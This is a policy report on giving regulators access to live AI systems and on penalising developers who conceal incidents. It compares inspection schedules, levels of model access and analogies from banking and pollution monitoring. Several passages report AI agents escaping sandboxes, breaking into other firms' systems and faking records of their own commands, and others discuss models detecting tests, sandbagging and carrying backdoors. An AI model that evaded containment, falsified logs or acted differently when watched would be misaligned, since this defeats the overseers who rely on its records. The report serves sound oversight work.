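# Regulator Access to Live AI Systems and Penalties for Concealment

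## What regulator access and concealment penalties are for

Regulator access to live AI systems and penalties for concealment are two tools for governing AI developers. Access means that a public authority's staff, or experts working for it, can examine an AI system while the company is running it, along with the records the system produces. A concealment penalty punishes a developer, usually with a fine, for hiding an incident or test result it was required to disclose. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several US state laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

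Governments have only begun to use either tool. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Its AI Office enforces these rules. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its systems has broken out of its limits, and that the existing duties come mostly from the states.

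### What a live system consists of

An AI system is built around a model. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces through training, determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Models are rarely used alone. The developer writes system instructions, a standing text that the model receives before each request and that sets its role and limits. The developer also adds safeguards, in the form of extra training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters that block some inputs and outputs. Many systems also have tools, such as a web browser, a program for running code or a connection to the company's files. A model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. Monitoring consists of the software and staff that watch what the system does and flag problems. A live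 system is all of this together, running for users or inside the developer's company.

Two systems with the same weights can carry quite different risks. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare public products with internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model it built. The public product refuses some requests and has narrow permissions. Inside the company, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let the system read the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Someone who has tested only the public product therefore knows rather little about the internal version.

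Even when regulators test the right system, their results can go out of date because the system keeps changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses an internal system in January, then spends February training it further every day, connecting new tools and rearranging the work it does. By March its abilities may differ substantially from those assessed, although each change looked minor at the time. One assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately. Public products are more stable because customers depend on them, but a developer can still rewrite the system instructions or loosen a filter without changing the weights. This is why *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports name the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a log of changes. Without those details, an investigator may reconstruct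 the event on a different system from the one that caused it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that third-party evaluations have typically examined model checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, through an interface that passes inputs in and outputs back. A tester limited to this has black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the text in which a model reasons before it answers, or versions without safeguards. White-box access extends to the model's weights and internal computations. All three terms describe access to a model, so even a tester with white-box access may never see the monitoring, permissions or logs of the system in which the model runs.

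### What developers know and outsiders don't

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they leave much of this unpublished, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines the same imbalance of information in lawsuits and identifies seven sources of it, including the model, the data, the computing infrastructure and the logs of what a system did after release. The logs are probably the most valuable to a regulator because they are the main evidence of how a system behaves in use. They can also be lost, and litigants have already fought over whether AI companies must retain them.

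The gap is even wider for internal systems. When a product is public, users complain about it and researchers, journalists and rivals examine it, so a regulator learns about it regardless of what the developer discloses. None of that happens with a system that only employees use. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem this creates. To show that a law covers an internal system, a regulator needs to know that the system exists and roughly what it can do, but it often can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027, partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to register, but registration doesn't tell the regulator which systems those companies run internally. Both RAISE and California's SB 53 also provide for quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, but these are summaries that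 leave out the test data needed to check them.

Developers decide much of what outsiders learn, and when. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about a breach by one of its agents. Outsiders sometimes find out more on their own. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on containing AI agents, cites a dataset from the research group Transluce that moved the earliest known agent activity in these incidents back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025, earlier than anything the companies had disclosed.

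Concealment here means withholding, falsifying or destroying information about an incident that the developer has a duty to disclose. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits or came close to doing so. A company that stays quiet when it has no duty to disclose is not concealing anything, and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions in the state laws. A company may also not know yet that it has something to disclose. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI has said it will take months to go through its petabytes of agent logs. Without access to the logs, a regulator has no good way to tell whether a developer is still looking or has found something and hidden it.

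### Reporting, audit, supervision and licensing

Four arrangements for narrowing the gap tend to run together in public debate, partly because a single law can contain several of them.

Under a reporting duty, the regulator relies on the developer's written account. In California, for example, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Reporting requires few resources and gives the regulator a record. Its weakness is that the developer makes the initial judgement about whether an event meets the definition and chooses how to describe it.

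In an outside audit, an independent party examines the company and gives a verdict. Audits can be used to test and monitor AI systems, verify what companies claim about them and check compliance with rules (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its new law, SB 315. Other audits are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for an external auditor as one of four layers of control but creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

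How much an auditor finds depends heavily on the terms of the audit. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers who later investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents had six days and seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact their report. The evaluators had no power to order the company to do anything in either case.

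Supervision differs from an audit more in who does it than in how often it happens. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, but private evaluators would still conduct them, while supervision is a job for public servants. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a combination of strong powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. The model is bank supervision, in which supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, review new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They can ask questions without suspecting a violation, and their responses range from informal advice to formal enforcement. Continuous supervision is the intensive version, in which the same staff follow one company constantly and can request information at any time.

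Wills concedes that this kind of discretion carries risks. Officials may grow too close to the industry or use their powers arbitrarily, and the secrets they hold make them a target for hackers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the essay, therefore supports supervision only if no other kind of regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The article argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. That judgement is contested and depends largely on whether reports and periodic audits are too weak.

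Licensing concerns permission. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposes licences so that only developers who meet safety requirements can proceed with their work. An authority learns little from a licence alone about what the holder does afterwards. In practice licensing and supervision overlap, because supervisors need some power over the companies. Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision, and that licences be revoked only in extreme cases. A large American bank is subject to all four arrangements: it needs a charter to operate, files regular reports, pays outside auditors and answers to government examiners.

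The phrase "supervised access" is also confusing because it can mean either access by a supervisor or access during which somebody supervises the visitor. AI companies have lately been interested in the second kind. People familiar with talks between developers and evaluators told Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. Charnock and colleagues likewise list watching evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they may carry out of the building as ways to protect trade secrets.

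Here supervised access means that named regulatory staff or experts examine a system under rules covering purpose, place, security and record-keeping, without taking away a copy of the model. This definition draws on both readings, since the visitors act for a public authority but accept limits. The most important question is who sets those limits. Information that a company regards as a trade secret can be the same information that an evaluator needs to judge a risk, as one of Reuters' sources said of past dealings with the companies, and a company that sets the limits alone will be tempted to define its trade secrets broadly.

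### Why the two tools belong together

A developer's monitoring might show an internal agent breaking into another firm's server without the victim noticing. The developer can expect an investigation, bad press and perhaps a delayed product if it reports the break-in, but if it says nothing, it loses only if somebody finds out. Managers who think about this coldly will weigh the fine against the chance of having to pay it. Economists call the fine multiplied by that chance the expected penalty. The detection probability is the chance that the regulator learns of the hidden event.

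A regulator that relies on a company's own reports will learn of a hidden event only through a leak, a whistleblower or a victim who traces the intrusion. If that is unlikely, even a very large fine can have little effect on the company's decision whether to conceal the event. Access makes detection more likely, because a supervisor who can request last month's monitoring alerts and compare them with that month's incident reports has a fair chance of spotting a missing report.

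Access makes concealment more likely to be discovered, but it fails if discovery carries no penalty. A company can answer requests slowly, hand over an edited log, let records expire on schedule or show inspectors a better-behaved version of the model than the one its staff use. If the worst consequence is a second request, the company risks little by obstructing, and the more damaging the hidden fact, the more it gains. The penalty therefore has to cover interference with access as well as failure to report.

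Sceptics can point out that companies already disclose a good deal without either tool. Fischer and Presta acknowledge that Anthropic published a report on its own breakouts and that OpenAI let outside investigators in after one of its incidents. President Trump told reporters when the accord was signed that AI firms should police themselves. Some of the companies' disclosures were detailed, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of incidents they cover, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether voluntary disclosure is enough. A more serious difficulty is that neither tool makes a developer look for problems. A company that fears a bad test result, and punishment for hiding it, can decline to run the test.

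Designers of a regulator access regime must first decide whether quarterly or yearly checks can keep up with systems that change daily, or whether staff must follow each company continuously. They must then decide what those staff may see, from outputs alone up to weights and internal logs. Access must not expose the model to theft, and inspectors need a way to confirm that the system they are shown is the one the company uses. They also need the legal power to compel access when a company refuses, and somebody has to employ inspectors who understand the technology and do not depend on the firms they inspect.

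The law must state which incidents and test results a developer has to disclose, and how soon, because it is unfair to punish a company for hiding something no rule required it to report. The size of the fine depends on how likely the regulator is to discover the concealment. A lower penalty for developers that report a problem before the regulator finds it (a self-reporting discount) may keep the threat of fines from discouraging tests and honest reports. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from other industries, where regulators have punished concealment for much longer than AI has been regulated.

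## Deciding whether periodic checks are enough

Most AI laws so far require checks on a fixed schedule, with quarterly reports in California and New York and a yearly audit in Illinois. Continuous supervision costs more and gives officials more power, so it needs a good reason.

Wills's main argument is that regulators don't yet know which risks from frontier AI will prove serious, and that detailed rules written now would probably go out of date. Supervisors can start with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and build expertise as they go. In the early years they might do little more than pass good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release.

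Supporters of the continuous version add that companies learn to game predictable checks, that these companies are too complex to understand from occasional visits, and that danger can arise between product releases. They also argue that an accident could be extremely damaging, and that there are few enough frontier developers for each to have its own team. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

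Continuous supervision of large American banks consists mostly of reading reports, which the banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Supervisors also meet bank staff regularly and examine a few topics in depth each year, but they do not sit in on every meeting. They mostly check whether the bank manages its own risks properly. A supervisor of AI developers working the same way might read a weekly summary of alerts from a developer's internal monitoring, talk to its safety team every fortnight, and occasionally try to repeat a surprising test result.

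### What happens between checks

The claim about timing has the most direct support from AI itself. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model. LawAI (2026) reports that by late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, within a few weeks of each other. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape can happen whenever agents are running, whether or not a release is near.

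Slower failures can also go unnoticed between checks. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, describe a bank that uses AI to decide which overdue borrowers get a phone call from a person and which get an automated message. The system keeps retraining itself to recover the most money per rupee spent. If it starts to neglect one group of customers, a quarterly review will reveal this only after thousands of accounts have been harmed. Instead of more frequent reviews, Juneja and Sane recommend that the bank record every decision along with the version of the system that made it, keep some accounts on the old method for comparison, and be able to switch back the same day.

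Their proposal separates how often inspectors look from how long the evidence survives, and the second can matter as much as the first. Suppose a developer deletes the logged traces of an incident after 30 days, and an inspector who visits within those 30 days always finds them. One inspection on a random date in the year then has a 30/365 chance of catching the incident, or about 8%. Four evenly spaced inspections raise the chance to about 33%, and monthly ones to about 99%. With *n* evenly spaced inspections a year and traces that last *T* days, the chance is *nT*/365, up to a maximum of 100%.

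Evenly spaced inspections work well only if the company can't plan around them. Quarterly inspections are about 91 days apart. A developer that runs a risky experiment the day after an inspection can delete the logs a month later, about 60 days before the next inspection, which reduces the chance of detection from 33% to zero. Random dates prevent this, but some inspections will then be close together and cover the same days twice. If inspectors pick each of *n* dates in a year independently, and the developer keeps the logs for *T* days, the chance that at least one inspection happens while the logs still exist is 1 − (1 − *T*/365)ⁿ.

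| Inspections a year | Traces last 30 days, even spacing | Traces last 30 days, random dates | Traces last 90 days, even spacing | Traces last 90 days, random dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% | 99% | 68% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% | 100% | 97% |

Requiring developers to keep their logs for 90 days therefore helps quarterly inspections find past incidents as much as tripling the number of inspections would. Storing logs usually costs less than employing inspectors, which weakens the case for continuous supervision for this purpose. However, keeping logs longer does not help inspectors find incidents sooner. Even with perfect records, a quarterly inspector learns of an incident 46 days late on average, which is a long time if an agent is still operating uncontrolled on someone's network.

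The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise the traces they see. If they miss half of them, monthly inspections find about 49% of incidents rather than 99%. OpenAI expects to need months to search its own agent logs, so recognising traces may well be the harder problem. A dedicated team should be better at this than visiting inspectors, because it knows what the company's logs normally look like.

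### Evidence from air pollution

It is hard to study whether organisations behave differently on inspection days, because nobody is measuring on the other days. Air pollution is an exception because satellites measure it on those days too. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates it has published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 such sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

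Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared at 490 sites after they closed. These findings make it hard to explain the gap by anything except the monitoring calendar.

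Local governments probably acted to improve the readings too, not just factories, because the EPA penalises areas rather than individual plants for dirty air. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. The average effect is small, but it is concentrated in the places and months where an accurate reading would have done the most damage, so a regulator who relied on the average would underestimate the problem.

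The benefit of more frequent monitoring is less clear, because two studies disagree about sites that measured every third day. Zou found a gap of under 0.3% at those sites, too small to distinguish from chance. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the EPA's own Office of Inspector General, used newer data, from 2014 to 2020, and a different measure of pollution. It found a gap of about 9% at sites that measured every third day and about 4% at daily sites when they were offline. Its results for sites that measured every sixth day were inconclusive.

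The watchdog's site-by-site comparison favours daily monitoring more clearly. Air quality was worse during offline periods at 35.7% of the intermittent sites and at only 3.6% of the daily ones. The inspectors stressed that this doesn't prove misconduct at any particular site. But they identified the public calendar as one likely cause and recommended restricting who receives it, and the EPA agreed.

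Daily monitoring also has a weakness if the monitored party can turn it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American air monitors tended to shut down on days when local officials had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. An AI developer that can pause its own logging could likewise do so during a sensitive experiment.

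China automated its air pollution monitoring stations, which made it much harder for local officials to alter the figures before the central government saw them. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution immediately before and after the day of automation, in 654 separate comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. The air is very unlikely to have worsened on exactly those days, so the increase mostly reflects how much officials had been underreporting. In their working paper, they also report that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

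The 35% is far larger than anything in the American averages, but it measures something else. The Chinese reform both automated data collection and made falsification harder, and the study can't separate the two effects. Automation also didn't end the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on the contractors that run the Chinese stations, shows air pollution dropping around the time that cities signed other contracts with those firms.

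How far the pollution studies apply to AI depends on what a developer would be hiding. A company can choose when to run a risky experiment, connect an agent to a new tool or delete a log, and it controls those choices much more tightly than a county controls its factories. It can't choose when an accident happens, so the studies are better evidence about deliberate risk-taking and record-keeping than about unplanned incidents.

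### When the test itself is the problem

More frequent checks don't help if the system being inspected can detect them. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. Regulators ran that test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the emissions controls fully on when these matched the test. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

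Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for repair, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve the next year's models without an explanation.

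A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test every week without learning anything. The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in normal use and under conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for. AI models can show a similar pattern even if nobody at the developer intends it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Continuous supervision addresses this only if supervisors look at what systems do in ordinary operation. A team that stays at the company all year but only reruns a standard set of tests would miss the same behavior as an annual auditor.

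### Are banks and nuclear plants fair comparisons?

Banking is the usual model for continuous supervision. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton professors, called bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI companies, because banks are too complex to govern by legislation alone and change too fast for one-time approval.

*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) explains more exactly why banks need supervisors. Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, points out that nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Regulators use substitutes, such as a minimum amount of capital for each type of loan, and banks can satisfy these while taking more risk than the rule's authors intended. For example, early international rules required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, and banks were soon offering a great many that lasted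 just under a year. Supervisors saw this happening, though it was invisible to outsiders.

This part of the comparison holds up well. Nobody can directly measure the risk that an AI system will cause a catastrophe either, and the thresholds in AI law are also substitutes for that measurement. A developer could train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, or move a risky activity from a public product to an internal one, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it.

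The comparison with banking is weaker on what supervisors are supposed to achieve. Capital and liquidity rules give bank supervisors at least a rough measure of how much risk society has decided to accept. Tarullo notes that where no such rule exists, supervisors have to decide this themselves. An AI supervisor would be in that position most of the time. This makes flexible oversight more useful, because there are few good rules to enforce, but also more dangerous, because supervisors have little guidance on when to stop. Governments also insure bank deposits, which gives them a reason to watch banks that doesn't apply to AI developers.

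Supervision also fails in banking. Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size within a few years before collapsing in March 2023. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. It had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Supervisors had access to all of this, but Tarullo finds that they looked almost exclusively at the bank's process for managing liquidity risk rather than at its actual liquidity. When the bank's models gave worrying results, the bank changed their assumptions, and supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly.

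An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake. Checking a developer's risk management takes fewer resources than checking its systems, and a company with excellent written procedures may still have an agent with far too many permissions. Tarullo cautions against concluding too much from bank failures, since nobody hears about the banks that supervisors saved. Taken together, the published studies suggest that supervision has made banks safer, though their results vary and most of their authors work with the banking agencies. Tarullo still doubts that supervision is effective enough to catch serious weaknesses in banks that comply with the rules.

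Nuclear power is a more distant comparison. American regulators have long kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and a reactor accident can cause the kind of harm that supporters of AI supervision worry about. But a reactor keeps much the same design for decades, and engineers agree on a measure of its safety, the yearly probability of damage to the core. Frontier AI has neither a stable design nor an agreed measure of safety. Resident inspectors also make more sense when the evidence is pumps and valves than when it is mostly files. The existence of these two regimes doesn't prove that they are well designed, since governments built up both partly in reaction to disasters.

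Wills concedes that many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative, and he takes this as a reason for monitoring without strict rules. That is reasonable if monitoring takes few resources and does little harm itself, which critics dispute.

### Objections to continuous supervision

The direct cost looks manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The same ratio for five AI developers would mean 75 to 100 people. At $500,000 per person per year, including overheads, the total would be at most $50 million a year, which the companies could pay through fees, as Conti-Brown and Werbach suggest. The developers would also spend their own staff time answering questions, which could cost more than the regulator's staff. The estimate depends on the number of companies being small. If 50 companies could train frontier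 models, the same approach would need up to 1,000 specialists, and a government would struggle to hire that many.

Developers also worry about slower releases. A supervisor with the power to delay a product may use it whenever in doubt, because officials get more blame for an accident than for a late launch. But the alternative in the United States has involved delays too. According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model shortly after release, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, before informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Officials who already knew the systems might have decided faster, though this has not been tested in AI. A legislature can also let a supervisor examine a system without letting it delay the release.

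Privacy is a harder problem for public products. Their logs contain users' conversations, including medical and legal ones, and a government team with constant access to them would itself be a surveillance risk. Supervisors can work from totals, flagged cases and samples with the names removed, but a long conversation may still reveal who wrote it. Continuous access is easiest to justify for internal deployment, where the privacy problem is much smaller because the logs mainly record the work of the company's own staff and agents.

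Another complaint is that supervisors' demands are vague. Wills accepts that companies may not always know how to comply, and Tarullo reports that banks complain of heavy-handed supervisors, sometimes with justification. Tarullo proposes tying supervision to the purpose of existing rules and stopping supervisors from quietly making those rules stricter. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to check whether a developer is keeping the promises in its own published safety framework. This gives the company fair notice, but it works poorly if the framework is vague, and it rewards companies for promising little.

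The objection that supervision creates a false sense of safety has the least satisfactory answer. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post on A Plebe's Site about Conti-Brown and Werbach's proposal, cites the 2023 bank failures as proof that government experts inside a company can miss basic errors. Customers and politicians may relax because they assume somebody competent is watching. Periodic checks have the same effect, and the Basel Committee, the international body of bank regulators, has warned that fixed rules can also give "false comfort". But a permanent team is likely to inspire more trust than an annual audit, so it does more damage when that trust is misplaced. Supervisors could reduce the problem by publishing each year which systems they did and did not examine.

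### When periodic checks suffice

Periodic checks work well for things that change slowly. A yearly audit is enough to check whether a developer has a written safety plan, trains its staff and restricts who can copy the weights, if someone follows up on the findings. Periodic checks can also be enough for a public system whose model, safeguards and tools stay the same between visits.

For systems that do change, whether periodic checks are enough depends largely on the records and the type of harm. If the developer must keep complete logs until after the next inspection and can't alter them, an inspector can reconstruct what happened between inspections. That reconstruction is enough when the harm is gradual and the company can undo it, as with the bank that neglects some of its borrowers. Juneja and Sane would likewise judge companies by results where outcomes are visible, traceable to a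 cause and reversible, and would control the process directly where harm is irreversible or spreads at machine speed.

Triggers can cover some of the remaining gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes government examinations of developers, along with disclosures about the automation of AI research every quarter and whenever there is a material change. The material-change trigger provides information when it is needed instead of on a fixed date. But the developer decides whether a change is material, so the company in Kwon and Casper's example, which alters its system slightly every day, might never report one.

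*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is justified only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the same goal. By that standard, the case for continuous supervision is strong for only part of a developer's work. It is strongest for internal agents that can run code, reach outside networks or help train other models, because they can cause harm long before the next quarterly visit. Whether a company has such agents is a fact about the company as a whole, which fits the argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. For smaller developers well behind the frontier, a retention rule and a few unannounced inspections would probably be enough.

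## Choosing what the regulator can see

A supervisor who visits every week but can only type questions into a finished chatbot will learn little about how the company trained it or what the company's own tests found. The supervisor could learn more with more access, but almost everything useful to the supervisor would also be useful to a competitor or a thief.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper is about outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Government inspectors face the same choices, and they can also ask for evidence that exists only once a system is running.

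### Black-box access

Sending a system inputs and reading its outputs is a good way to find out whether it will do a particular thing when asked. If an inspector gets a chatbot to write working malware, the developer can't rebut that result by pointing to its safety procedures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this kind of access, known as black-box access, because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

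The same paper goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, because a system may behave differently when the inputs look like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a mixture of conversations and asked it which were tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of those from real users. It recognised most of the tests by their exam-style questions and similar formatting.

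A clean result is also weak evidence that a behaviour never happens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, so an inspector who asked each question once would have called it fairly safe. But when the researchers let its word choice vary and collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

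An inspector with black-box access also cannot tell whether a model that refuses a request is capable of fulfilling it. Query limits make this harder to determine, although a developer can easily lift them.

Black-box access to a public product exposes almost nothing that a customer couldn't see. The main danger is theft of the inspector's login, which would be far more serious if the login gave access to an unreleased model. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models from one of its researchers' machines in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing.

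### Grey-box access

The most useful form of grey-box access is probably a version of the model without its safeguards. If this version can write the malware that the public one refused to write, safety depends on the safeguards, which the inspector can test separately by switching the filters on and off. Weak filters matter less if the model can't write the malware even without safeguards.

A model's reasoning text can show whether it suspected a test or held back on purpose. Some developers can also provide log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. An inspector can use these to estimate how often the model would give a particular short answer, without asking the question thousands of times. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the inspector's own examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

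The added value of the reasoning text is uncertain. Williams and colleagues used an AI grader to estimate how often several OpenAI models misbehaved. Its estimates were off by a factor of 3.1 on average without the reasoning text and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to follow or learn to hide their intentions. An inspector should use the text to find leads and check them against what the system did.

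Grey-box access requires the developer to prepare and host special versions of its model and to keep staff available to explain them. A version without safeguards could help a criminal. Log-probabilities are also a risk, though a less obvious one, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. METR staff accidentally put some output from sensitive models in the wrong database, and in May 2026 a bug in a public METR website made it reachable from outside. METR found no sign that the attackers then probing its systems had reached the data.

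### White-box access

An inspector with white-box access can read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (how a small change to each weight would alter the result). Researchers use these to look for internal patterns associated with lying. They also alter activations directly to bring out behaviour that no ordinary input has triggered.

White-box methods are the best available way to look for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Charnock and colleagues think that backdoors are very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the complete training data. White-box methods can also help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

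Almost all of the evidence for these methods comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that deeper access of any kind has depended on what developers choose to offer. So it is hard to say how much a regulator would gain from white-box access to a frontier system.

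White-box access carries the greatest security risk, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. To limit that risk, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while inspectors send commands through an interface or work on site, in a secure room if necessary. Since the benefit is unproven and the potential loss is large, a regulator would do well to reserve white-box access for a specific suspicion that other evidence can't confirm or rule out.

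### Records and interviews

Some questions are more about the company than the model. Training records can show whether the developer removed dangerous material from the data, or rewarded a behaviour that later caused trouble. Internal test results let an inspector check published claims. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as why a team abandoned a test.

Developers can give such information in more or less detail. At one extreme, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This assurance required little of OpenAI, and METR could not check it. Full test reports and transcripts would let an evaluator find mistakes, but they may also contain hazardous biological information or a working method for defeating a safeguard.

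The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what investigators can and can't learn from incident logs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first gave the three investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report. Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers also helped them understand how the company had assembled the data.

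METR could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. It could read what the agents had done but could not test what that model would do in a slightly different situation. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some records of their own commands. The fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

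The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 in free computing credits to have AI agents search it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if the agents doing the search had misled it. A regulator that wants to examine incident logs needs its own budget for this work, and preferably a model from a different company.

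Even with good logs, investigators may not learn why the agents misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks they need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use automated searches of the training data to find similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

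Documents can be more sensitive than access to a model. METR sorts the company data it holds into four grades of sensitivity and puts information about architecture, training methods, release dates and internal incidents in the highest, above access to models without safeguards. An inspector who asks for training records instead of white-box access may therefore be asking for something the developer guards more closely.

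### Three access levels for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, saved versions from training, versions without refusal training, reasoning text, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | Activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to filters |
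| Information | System instructions, tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Detailed tool settings, methods behind internal tests | Detailed contents of training data, full test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access |
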